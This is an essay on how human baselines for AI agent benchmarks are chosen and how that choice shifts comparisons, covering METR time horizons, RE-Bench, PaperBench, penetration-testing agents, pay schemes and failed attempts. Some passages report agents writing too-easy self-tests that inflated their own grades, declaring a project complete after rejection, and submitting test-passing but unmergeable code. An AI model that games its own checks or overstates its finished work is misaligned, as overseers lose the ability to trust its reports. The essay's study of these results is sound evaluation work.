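| *GameWorld* | 1 graduate student who had practiced | 77.1% | 63.3% |
| AI GameStore (browser games) | Median player in a study of 106 people recruited online, with two minutes per game | 100 by definition | 120 to 149 across three runs |
| BabyVision (mazes and tangled lines) | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | 92.3% | 63.2% |

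The agent beats the typical online player on AI GameStore. On BabyVision, however, it scores 29 points below ordinary graduates at following a line through a tangle, a task that requires no expertise. A researcher who compared the agent only with specialists, on specialist work, would probably not notice this weakness.

### Ten professionals on a live network

The best comparison so far on professional cybersecurity work is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Ten professionals and several AI agents tested a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines.

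The researchers looked for professionals through referrals, cybersecurity communities and professional organizations. Candidates reported their own education, certificates and record of published vulnerabilities, and the researchers chose ten. Each received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. People and agents used the same kind of virtual machine. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of work by ARTEMIS, their own agent.

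Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity, with severity points ranging from 1 for a minor weakness to 8 for a critical one. Participants who identified a weakness but did not exploit it lost some of the difficulty points. The best professional scored 111.4. One version of ARTEMIS, which combined models from several companies, came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine professionals. It would also have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone, so the result doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the two.

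One version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but this is less decisive than it sounds because the professionals' scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4. Another version, which used only GPT-5, scored 53.2 and beat five of them. With ten different professionals, either version could easily have moved up or down a few places. The winning professional had also done a lot of reconnaissance on the network before receiving the virtual machine, and so was less new to the task than the others.

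Lin and colleagues report that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional penetration tester. The version that came second may not be one of the $18 versions. The agents in this study ran on models that are now more than a year old, so the ranking probably understates what current agents can do.

### Experts as judges

Agents did much worse on two tasks that METR added in November 2026 to test judgment in AI research. In one, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often been skeptical of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the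 results.

These results suggest that agents are further behind experts on open-ended work than on tasks that a program can check. But the first task uses experts as judges rather than as the baseline. Measuring the gap would require knowing how often METR's staff approve another researcher's design when they don't know who wrote it. If they would accept half of those designs, a score of zero shows a very large gap, but it is weaker evidence that the models are behind if they would reject most of them.

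### Average, best and pooled

After choosing whom to test, researchers can still get quite different baselines from the same results. They can report the average person's score, the best person's score, or the score of the pooled group, which gets credit for a task if anyone in it succeeds.

Suppose that five people each attempt 100 tasks, and that each person has a 0.3 probability of solving any given task. The average score is about 30%. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all five fail a task is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

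1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The five people are equally able, but by luck the best of them will usually score around 35%. An agent with a score of 50% is therefore well above every person in the study but 33 points below the group.

Five people working as a team might not reach the group's 83%. The pooled score assumes that when team members disagree, they always work out which of them is right. It also gives people five attempts at each task, so the fair comparison would be an agent that has five attempts and gets credit if any of them succeeds.

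Whether a model outperforms human teams can depend on whether the teams' results are averaged or pooled. In 2025, Epoch AI held a human competition on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. About 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts, divided into eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to attempt 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, and the teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, then a recent model, solved about 22%, so it did better than the average team but worse than the teams combined.

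If each of the eight teams had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, pooling their successes would have given 1 − 0.81⁸, or about 81%. The actual figure was 35% because the teams mostly solved the same problems. Models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's October review of AI forecasts. The competition used only a small selection of the FrontierMath problems, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that models now beat all of these human baselines.

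The ten penetration testers' findings overlapped much less. Apart from two vulnerabilities that most of them noticed, they tended to find different ones, and together they found 49. Individually, they averaged about seven valid findings, with a maximum of 13, while the best version of ARTEMIS made nine. The average is the better baseline for a university that wants to replace one tester, but the university should use the 49 if it wants to know whether a single agent would find everything worth fixing.

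*ARC-AGI-3* uses more than one of these ideas. Its claim that humans can solve every game is based on pooled results and requires two people to succeed at each game. The agent's score uses the middle successful player as the baseline. The foundation also calculates a "best first-run playthrough", which adds up the fewest actions anyone needed on each level. Different people can set those records, so the total doesn't represent a real player. It would be a much harder target for agents.

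### The case for experts and the case for novices

People who favor expert baselines argue, as Rein does, that agents should be compared with those who do the work. A lay baseline also becomes uninformative sooner, because laypeople would score close to zero on many technical tasks, and any agent that made some progress would count as above human level.

Experts are hard to define and expensive to test. A baseline described as "expert" may come from ten people or, as on *GameWorld*, from one, and experts vary a lot. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, calculated that the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the recorded times were consistently too high or too low by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another. An expert's score also reflects both ability and years of accumulated knowledge.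 A model trained on most of the internet may match that knowledge and still be bad at working out something unfamiliar.

That last point is the main argument for novices. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If this is what researchers want to measure, they should put people and agents in front of something that neither has seen before, so that nobody benefits from earlier training. Laypeople are also far easier to find, which is how the foundation could test 486 of them. (Studies of misuse recruit novices for another reason, to see how much an AI model helps them.)

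One objection to novice baselines is that people don't stay novices for long. If the difference between *GameWorld*'s two players came mostly from practice, then some study raised the score by 22 points, and a baseline from first attempts badly understates what people can do by the end of a week. Employers care about how people perform after some practice, and an agent that beats first-time players may still lose to the same players on their second day.

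The other reply is harder to answer. Researchers can ask people whether they have played a game before, but it is much harder to establish that a model has never trained on something similar. Chollet's foundation keeps most of its games private for this reason. It also tries to make them unlike the public ones, because it believes that models trained on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its earlier benchmarks. Private games only reduce the problem, since a company can still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind. A larger study could fix the problem with expert baselines, which is mostly a lack of money, but recruiting more people would not make a model new to a task.

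## Outsiders and insiders: familiarity with the project

A software engineer with ten years' experience who has just joined a company can spend most of a morning on a bug that a colleague would fix in five minutes. The newcomer has plenty of expertise, meaning skill that carries over between jobs, but no context. Kwa and colleagues illustrate context with a maintainer, someone responsible for keeping a piece of software working. A maintainer can guess the cause of a bug from similar past bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organization would want a quick patch or a thorough repair.

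Credentials and screening tests help researchers select for expertise, but not for familiarity with the project. METR's contractors are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the baseline times, but they know less about the work than an employee would, which lengthens them. METR limits the second effect by writing tasks that need little context. Much real work needs more, so METR also ran a small experiment on its own code.

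### Six repairs to METR's own software

METR took five recent issues (requests for bug fixes or other changes) from an internal code repository. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so there were six tasks. They were real work for METR's staff, and the models had not seen the solutions in training. METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, had outside contractors attempt the issues, and ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 at least five times on each task.

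Maintainers graded the work by hand, as they would when deciding whether to merge a colleague's code into the project. Code they could merge as it stood got 1, and code they could merge despite trivial flaws got 0.75. Code that needed minor changes first got 0.25, and code that needed a fundamental rewrite got 0. METR has contractor times for four of the six tasks.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
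|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first job | 235 min | — | — | — | 0 |
| Issue 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 14 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | — | — | — | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0 |

METR reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. In Issue 1, a script that draws charts crashed because it couldn't find the location where it was meant to save an image. The contractor took 76 minutes longer than the maintainer to fix it but didn't produce a better repair, since both got full marks.

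Issue 8 was harder. Its description was a single sentence about how METR's code resamples its data to calculate error margins, with no hint of where to look or what a good solution would be. The maintainer got full marks in 20 minutes. The contractor worked for 113 minutes, 5.7 times as long, and produced a solution that still needed changes. That ratio understates the gap, because the contractor would have needed even longer to match the maintainer's work.

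The contractors' extra time was fairly constant, between 64 and 93 minutes on all four tasks. We would expect this if outsiders spend a little over an hour learning the code and then work at roughly a maintainer's speed. The ratio of contractor to maintainer time would then shrink on longer jobs. With an extra 80 minutes on the 235-minute job, a contractor would take only about 1.3 times as long as a maintainer. METR's few timings on SWE-bench Verified fit this pattern, since contractors badly overran the estimates only on the easiest issues.

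But long jobs may also require more context. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, most tasks that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. An outsider on such a job might have to keep stopping to find things out.

### Why the agents looked like contractors

The agents did much worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. On METR's main tasks, GPT-4o had a 50% time horizon of about nine minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 29 and o1 about 39. The table uses the time horizon formula to convert these into predicted success rates for the four issues that contractors attempted, assuming a slope of 1, which is close to that of real models.

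| Agent | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 25% | 36% |
| o1 | 83% | 31% | 43% |

The comparison is rough because the actual scores include partial credit, but the contractors' times are clearly the better predictors. Issue 11, a request for simple comments in ten Python files, shows why. It took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the agents failed in all of about 30 attempts. Someone who knows the code can write such comments almost from memory, but the agents and the contractors didn't know it and first had to work out what the files did.

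The contractors and the models had different weaknesses, though. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors often didn't know the project's tools and techniques. The models had good knowledge of both but difficulty with the wider context of a real codebase. The two weaknesses may have had about the same effect by coincidence, and a new model could handle context better while the contractors' weakness stayed the same.

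Four issues with one contractor time each are too few to establish whether the agents resemble contractors. o1 did well on the two issues that contractors finished fastest and scored zero on the other two, but there are only six ways to choose two issues out of four, so this match would occur by chance one time in six. The agents are also about two years old, and nobody has shown that current ones resemble contractors.

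### Reading instructions and remembering facts

Some of the contractors' difficulties came from a lack of expertise more than a lack of context. For example, one question that came up was what bootstrapping is, a standard statistical method that many outside specialists could have explained. The ratio of 5 to 18 therefore reflects differences in both expertise and context.

METR reviewed 50 recordings from its main human baselines and found two further causes of delay. One was reading instructions and submitting answers, without which many short tasks would be 1.3 to 4 times shorter. The other was that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of background facts, such as how to set up port forwarding (a way of redirecting network traffic). An employee who sets up port forwarding every week would not need to look it up, and neither would most models.

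These delays suggest that METR's task lengths somewhat overestimate how long the work takes a practiced professional. They don't justify dividing every length by 5 or 18, because METR designed its main tasks, unlike the internal issues, to need little context.

### Replacing an employee

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's human baselines make AI look more capable than it is. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 can sometimes complete a task that takes a METR contractor five hours. If an engineer with more relevant expertise would need only one hour, Witkin writes, the five-hour figure misleads readers about how well the model can substitute for engineers. His evidence includes the 50 recordings and the 5-to-18-times gap. He also objects that METR paid contractors by the hour.

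Witkin treats that gap as a difference in expertise, although much of it probably comes from context. He supports his point better when he quotes HCAST's developers, who admit that baseliners sometimes got tasks only loosely related to their expertise. METR could fix that by matching people to tasks more carefully. Finding baseliners with context is harder, because METR wrote most of the tasks itself and nobody has spent years working on them.

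METR did not comment on the article before publication, but it accepts much of the criticism elsewhere. On its time horizons page, METR says its task lengths are probably overestimates, because the humans and AI agents have much less context than professionals doing similar work. It therefore compares its baseliners to new hires and freelancers, and warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), adds that top engineers would be faster than the contractors, and that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to the agent.

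So Witkin and METR largely agree about which way the times are off. Witkin is right that contractor times are the wrong baseline for a manager who wants to replace an experienced employee. An agent with a horizon of 81 minutes in contractor time would complete about half of all jobs like Issue 1, each of which takes a maintainer five minutes. A manager who thought the agent could do 81 minutes' worth of a maintainer's work would overestimate it by a factor of 16.

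The manager would also need someone to check the results. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each attempt. At that rate, an agent that succeeds half the time requires seven minutes of checking per good repair, which is longer than the maintainer would take to do the job. (Easier issues were quicker to grade, so the real figure for Issue 1 is probably lower.)

METR's comparison works better for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, who would also have to learn the code. It fits new hires only at first, because they learn the code as they work. After a month, the contractor who needed 81 minutes for Issue 1 would presumably fix a similar bug much faster, while an agent that keeps no memory between tasks would have to relearn the code each time.

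METR's point that agents lack context too is a good reason to consider the test fair, but it doesn't help an employer choosing between an agent without context and an employee with it. The point is also hard to reconcile with Rein's rule that baseliners should be people who do such work in the real world (Filan, 2026, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*), since the people who fix bugs in METR's own repository are its maintainers.

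Agents might eventually gain context as employees do, which is one reason Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month time horizon as a milestone. New hires begin to finish onboarding after about a month, so an agent that could handle a month-long task might also be able to learn a workplace. METR's tasks don't test this reasonable guess, because they are self-contained and give an agent no workplace to learn.

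### Whether insiders would accept the work

Insiders are faster than outsiders, and they may also have stricter standards for what counts as finished. METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, tested this with 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the tests the maintainers had written to check their solutions.

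The agent's code passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the original work.

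Missing private knowledge can't easily explain these failures, because METR checked that the issues were clear and that the projects discussed their work in public. But both projects have high standards for documentation and testing, which a regular contributor would follow without a reminder. The agent concentrated on making the code work. METR suggests that this helps explain why AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in the trial that supplied the issues (METR, 2026).

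The study was small, and its reviewers were METR staff rather than the projects' maintainers. It also had no human comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether the reviewers would have accepted good human work.

A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), fixed these problems. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions, along with human solutions that their projects had merged years earlier, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions. METR adjusted the agents' results for this strictness and still found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests.

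The 68% figure also helps interpret the August study. If its reviewers had been equally strict, four solutions as good as the human ones would all have failed only about 1% of the time (0.32⁴). The agent's solutions were therefore probably worse than the human ones, even though the sample was tiny.

In both studies, the agent could submit its work only once. A new employee whose code came back with comments would normally correct it and resubmit it. METR thinks better prompting could also fix many of the agents' problems.

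## How long the humans are given

With a one-hour limit, METR would have recorded the contractor's 81-minute repair of Issue 1 as a failure. Benchmark developers have to decide how long people may work, and they can do this in three ways:

- Everyone gets the same amount of time, and the best score each person reaches counts. RE-Bench works like this, with eight hours per attempt.
- Everyone works towards the same target score, and the time they take counts. HCAST works like this.
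- People and agents get the same amount of money, which pays for wages on one side and for model usage and computing on the other. Developers rarely do this.

Giving people a fixed time suits open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, because the result can nearly always be improved a little more. Letting people work until they reach a target score requires a clear end point, and it doesn't measure how much better they could do if they continued.

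METR's time horizon requires a length for every task, so Kwa and colleagues rate each RE-Bench problem at eight hours, the time limit for the human participants. If METR had stopped them after four hours, the same problems would have been rated as four-hour tasks, presumably with a lower pass mark.

### RE-Bench at two, eight and 32 hours

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, is a clear example of a benchmark whose result depended on the time budget. It has seven problems in machine-learning research. Two are about speed: shortening the running time of a training script, and writing a fast program for a graphics processor (GPU). Three involve improving a language model's predictions, for example by repairing a model whose internal word representations have been scrambled. The last two are to turn the old model GPT-2 into a chatbot and to get GPT-3.5 to solve programming puzzles.

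More than 60 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, about ten per problem, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. The experts came from the same pool of contractors as the HCAST baseliners but, unlike them, could use AI tools. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

| Time budget | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
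| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high |

The people, problems and models were the same in the first and last rows, but the first row alone would suggest that agents were far better than experts at this kind of research, and the last row alone would suggest the opposite.

On RE-Bench, the agents gained quickly and then leveled off, while people started slowly and kept improving. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a later study from OpenAI, describes the same pattern. It suggests that o1 is good at writing a lot of code at the start but then fails to work out how to improve it. People may spend their first hours digesting the material. If that was also true on RE-Bench, the experts scored very low after two hours, and the agents' four-to-one lead at that point is less impressive than it sounds.

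The pattern didn't hold equally on every problem. Stanford HAI reports that agents could write the GPU programs faster than any of the experts.

### One long run or many short ones

In Stanford HAI's chart of RE-Bench results, the time budget is the time per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. Human attempts lasted eight hours, so the human score at 32 hours is the best of four attempts, mostly by different people. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, which could be a large gain because experts vary a lot. The chart shows that four experts working separately beat the agents comfortably, but not how much one expert would have gained from working for four days.

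Evaluators also have to decide how to divide the agent's time. A 32-hour budget could cover one 32-hour run, four eight-hour runs or 64 half-hour runs. If the agent's performance levels off early, starting again is a better use of the time than continuing.

Take an invented agent that has a 5% chance of reaching a target within half an hour and makes no progress after that. One eight-hour run still has a 5% chance of success. Sixteen independent half-hour runs use the same eight hours, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

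1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

With 64 runs, which use 32 hours in total, it is 96%. If the runs take place at the same time on different machines, all 64 finish in half an hour.

Giving an agent only one long run may understate what it can achieve in that time. But reporting the best of many short runs can hide that the agent doesn't benefit from working longer on a single attempt, which matters if the real job can't be restarted every half hour.

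Keeping the best of sixteen runs also requires a reliable way to identify it, and without one the extra attempts help much less. RE-Bench provides a score on most problems while the work is under way. On AppSci-Bench, the agent builds an AI system for a client and has to write its own tests, which Srivastava and colleagues found were too easy. In 65% of builds, the system scored nearly perfectly on the agent's tests, which leaves little basis for choosing between systems. When Claude Opus 4.8 revised its systems, its own grades rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, while its scores on the benchmark's hidden tests rose by 3.2.

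### Newer models on RE-Bench

By early 2026, the eight-hour result had reversed. METR reports pass rates for two Claude models on four of the RE-Bench problems, where passing means reaching the average human score after about eight hours.

| Problem | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn GPT-2 into a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming puzzles | 25% | 100% |
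| Predict the best model size from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a scrambled model | 50% | 100% |

METR's suite contained one other RE-Bench problem at the time, which Opus 4.5 already passed on every run.

The problems are public, so METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on them. Anthropic said it had not, and METR considers the scores legitimate. METR also says that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at this kind of optimization problem, so the jump may not carry over to other research.

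These pass rates don't settle the 32-hour comparison, because the pass mark is the average of single human attempts, and the best of four would be a higher standard. Models have improved considerably since Opus 4.6, so current agents may well beat that standard too. But a pass rate close to 100% shows only that an agent exceeds the pass mark, not by how much.

### Machine-learning PhDs over 48 hours

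PaperBench gave its human participants much longer. The task is to reproduce the results of a recent machine-learning paper from scratch, without looking at the original code. Graders check the work against a list of requirements that the benchmark's developers wrote with one of the paper's authors, and the score is a weighted percentage of the requirements met. The benchmark covers 20 papers, with 8,316 requirements in total.

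Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, and screened them with a technical test. They covered four of the papers, with three people attempting each. The participants worked part-time over four weeks and could use AI assistants. After the first week, only the person with the best result on each paper continued. Participants recorded their hours on timesheets, including time when their experiments ran unattended.

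On the other side, o1 worked for 36 hours on each paper, and the researchers graded its work after one, three, six, 12 and 36 hours. It was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. People overtook it after about 24 hours. At 48 hours they had reached 41.4% on three of the papers, compared with 26.6% for o1. (The human attempt on the fourth paper ended at 24 hours.)

The human figure comes from the best of three people, each working on a paper they felt confident about, while o1's is an average over three runs. An average participant would have scored lower, and might have overtaken o1 later or not at all.

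The leveling off seems real. On the full set of 20 papers, raising o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 increased its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. Changing o1's set-up made a bigger difference. In the standard set-up, o1 could stop at any time, often stopped early, and scored 13.2%. The 24.4% came from a version that could not stop early and was instructed to work in small steps. The same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%, so it does not help every agent.

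Agents have since improved on PaperBench as well. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), an agent called AiScientist scored 57% and 61% in two configurations on one of the 20 papers. Both scores are above the PhDs' 41.4%, but that figure is an average over three papers, and the grading may differ.

Even recent agents don't always use the time they have, and reporting only the hours allowed would leave this out. *1GC-7RC* (2026) gave agents between 40 minutes and two hours for small machine-learning problems. Most used nearly all of it, but OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 stopped after about half on average. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects that lasted days, in which both agents left more than half of their model usage budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly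 after its own automated reviewer rejected the paper again. In one of the projects, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction in the remaining 110 hours.

### Short time limits

Few benchmark developers can pay for 48 hours of work per person, so most set much shorter limits. On tasks where people start slowly, a short limit favors the agent. It also makes low human scores hard to interpret, because the evaluator can't distinguish people who couldn't do the task from people who ran out of time.

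For people playing ARC-AGI-3, the 90-minute session was probably a tighter limit than the 30-minute cutoff per game. The session left about ten minutes for each game, and successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. Somebody who needed 25 minutes for one game had less time for the others. *ARC-AGI-3* also defines an attempt as lasting less than 30 minutes, so its statistics seem to exclude anyone who reached the cutoff.

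ARC-AGI-3 limits agents' actions instead of their time. The foundation stops an agent on any level where it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline, mainly to save money. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since finishing a level with that many actions would earn only (1/5)², or 4%. But the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent stopped on the second level presumably never reaches the third. It might have done well there, so it could lose more than 4%.

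On AppSci-Bench, people had a soft limit of four hours and agents running in the benchmark's own scaffolding had a limit of three, but Opus 4.8 typically finished a build in about 13 minutes. People could take 18 times as long, and on average they scored only slightly higher. On the hardest job, a customer-service system for a bank, the two people scored 0.09 and 0.21. Another day might have helped them a lot or not at all. Grading their work at several points, as Starace and colleagues did, would have shown whether they were still improving when they stopped.

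Time limits also affect target-score designs. HCAST baseliners had up to eight hours, so a person who needed ten would count as a failure, and the task's recorded length would be based only on people who finished within the limit.

### Equal hours, equal cost and equal attempts

An evaluator trying to treat people and agents equally could give both the same number of hours, the same amount of money or the same number of attempts. Each choice gives the agent very different opportunities.

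Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour run of o1 on one paper cost $400 in model usage. Suppose that a person with a machine-learning PhD earns $100 an hour (an assumed wage) and works on the paper for 48 hours. Leaving out the cost of GPUs, the three comparisons are:

| What is equal | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 48 hours, $4,800, 1 attempt | 48 hours, $1,600, 4 runs |
| Cost | 48 hours, $4,800, 1 attempt | 144 hours, $4,800, 12 runs |
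| Attempts | 48 hours, $4,800, 1 attempt | 12 hours, $400, 1 run |

In general, the number of agent runs that cost as much as one human attempt is

n = wh/c

where w is the hourly wage, h is the number of hours the person works and c is the cost of one run. At $100 an hour, n is 12. At $25 an hour it would be only three.

Picking the best run also requires grading each one, which costs about $66 per run with a language model. This raises c to $466 and reduces the number of runs to ten. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The margins of error that Starace and colleagues report suggest that o1's runs on a single paper have a standard deviation of roughly five points at most. Choosing the best of ten would then raise o1's score from 26.6% to at most about 35%. The PhDs would still be ahead at equal cost, but their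 lead could shrink from 15 points to around six.

This estimate favors the humans by counting only the wages of the person who finished, although two others also spent a week on each paper. But it also favors the agent by including full wages for hours when the person's machine was running unattended, and by allowing the agent's runs to be chosen using a list of requirements that would not exist in a real project.

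Matching humans and agents on cost can matter more when the agent is cheap. Lin and colleagues scored both on ten hours of work, but a professional penetration tester would charge $600 for those hours, enough for 33 hours of the cheaper versions of ARTEMIS.

Equal-cost results also go out of date when prices change. If model usage for a PaperBench run cost a tenth as much, $4,800 would buy about 45 graded runs instead of ten, and the agent's best score would probably rise even if the model hadn't improved.

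## Pay, failed attempts and the human number that results

The way baseliners are paid can affect their recorded times as well as the cost of the baseline. If they can earn more by working slowly, guessing or giving up, those times will partly reflect the pay scheme.

### Hourly pay and bonuses

HCAST baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour and could earn two bonuses, according to the passages of the HCAST paper that Witkin quotes. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on it. Whoever completed it fastest also received their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. On a task that took an average of four hours, a baseliner paid $80 an hour would receive $160 for completing it and another $320 for being the fastest.

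Witkin considers hourly pay about the worst choice for a study of how long work takes, because people earn more by taking longer. Only one person per task could win the speed bonus, so the average baseliner would still have had a financial reason to work slowly. This is right for a single task, since the baseliner in the example earns $480 for succeeding in four hours without being the fastest and $640 for stretching the same work to six.

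But Witkin also reports that 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each, and this changes the calculation. A baseliner who finishes in four hours and spends the next two on another task also earns $640, and is already two hours into earning the next bonus. Slow work therefore pays only when no other task is available. (It also raises the average time and with it the success bonus, but if four people attempt the task, two extra hours add only $20.)

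METR was more worried about people stopping too soon. Kwa and colleagues write that the scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early to move on to tasks with higher expected earnings. Suppose the same baseliner is stuck and thinks that four more hours would give a 20% chance of success. The expected success bonus for those hours is $32, compared with $112 for a new task of the same length with a 70% chance of success. The hourly pay is the same either way, so the baseliner would expect to earn more by switching.

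A quick guess can pay even better. If it has a 20% chance of being right and would probably be the fastest solution, it is worth up to $96 in expected bonuses for a few minutes' work. METR prevented this on SWAA's multiple-choice questions by allowing only one selection.

Slow work makes tasks look longer, and lucky guesses make them look shorter. No figures show which effect was larger. METR's review of 50 recordings does not mention idling, but people can work slowly without looking idle. An experiment that paid two groups differently for the same tasks would show which effect is larger.

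Witkin adds that most full-time software engineers are salaried, so hourly pay doesn't reproduce their working conditions either. This objection is fair if the reference population is employees, but weaker if it is freelancers, as METR suggests, since many freelancers charge by the hour.

Pay schemes in other studies rewarded different behavior. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, paid a $5 bonus per solved game, which made it sensible to leave hard games unfinished.

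Lin and colleagues paid each penetration tester $2,000 for at least ten hours of work, regardless of what they found. A flat fee removes the reason to guess or work slowly, but also any financial reason to keep looking for vulnerabilities after ten hours. SWE-Lancer's freelancers earned a fixed amount for each finished job and nothing for failed attempts, which rewards speed. Even if someone had recorded completion times for SWE-Lancer, they would therefore not be directly comparable with HCAST's.

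### What METR does with failures

METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only. On its selection of HCAST tasks, it kept 286 of about 460 attempts, or 62%. The others failed or had problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. (The larger total of 558 attempts includes RE-Bench.)

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. First, working out how the chance of success on each task rises with time would require far more attempts. Second, people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

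Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes models look less capable. The bias is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

Take an invented task that three people complete in one, two and eight hours. METR's geometric mean is

(1 × 2 × 8)^(1/3) ≈ 2.5 hours

and the arithmetic mean is

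(1 + 2 + 8)/3 ≈ 3.7 hours

METR uses the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a normal distribution) and because the geometric mean predicts models' performance better. In a post for METR in early 2026, Thomas Kwa estimates that arithmetic means would be about 25% higher. The geometric mean better describes how long a typical person takes, but the arithmetic mean is better for budgeting many such tasks, since the slow attempts cost money too.

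Now suppose that a fourth person works on the task for eight hours and then quits. Under METR's rule the estimate stays at 2.5 hours, as if this attempt had never happened. But it does provide information, namely that one person in four needed more than eight hours. Counting the attempt as exactly eight hours gives

(1 × 2 × 8 × 8)^(1/4) ≈ 3.4 hours

which is still too low, because the person had not finished. If they would have needed 16 hours, the geometric mean would be four.

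Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for such unfinished observations. Medical researchers use it when a study ends before every patient has died. The method treats the fourth attempt as a time of "more than eight hours" and uses the distribution of the other times to estimate how much longer it would have taken. If times vary as much as METR has estimated for its baseliners, the result is about 3.7 hours, nearly 50% above METR's figure. It matches the arithmetic mean of the first three times only by coincidence. Kwa agrees that this method would increase METR's task lengths.

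Survival analysis also addresses most of METR's concern about people who gave up early. If the fourth person had quit after 20 minutes, we would know only that they needed more than 20 minutes. Nearly everyone does on a task of this length, so the estimate would rise by less than a minute. Early quitters are not a strong reason, then, to ignore people who worked all day and failed.

The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Survival analysis assumes that people who quit would have taken about as long as others who were still working at that point, but people who quit because they didn't know the field might have needed days. Their attempts belong in a baseline for all of METR's contractors, but not in one for people who already have the relevant expertise, which is the group METR says it wants to measure.

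Using only successful attempts also changes whose times count. If nine out of ten people complete an easy task, its length reflects a fairly ordinary contractor, but if only two out of ten complete a hard one, its length reflects two people who are probably among the best. The times for METR's longer tasks may therefore come from stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. ARC-AGI-3's action counts also have this selection problem.

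### The baseliners' own time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also applied the time horizon method to their human baseliners, using their failures as well as their successes. This gave a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task.

On that measure, agents overtook people some time ago. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the same paper, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. If the baseliners' success rate falls with task length as in the formula for agents, with a slope of 1, they would complete only

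1/(1 + 8/1.5) ≈ 16%

of eight-hour tasks. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would complete half.

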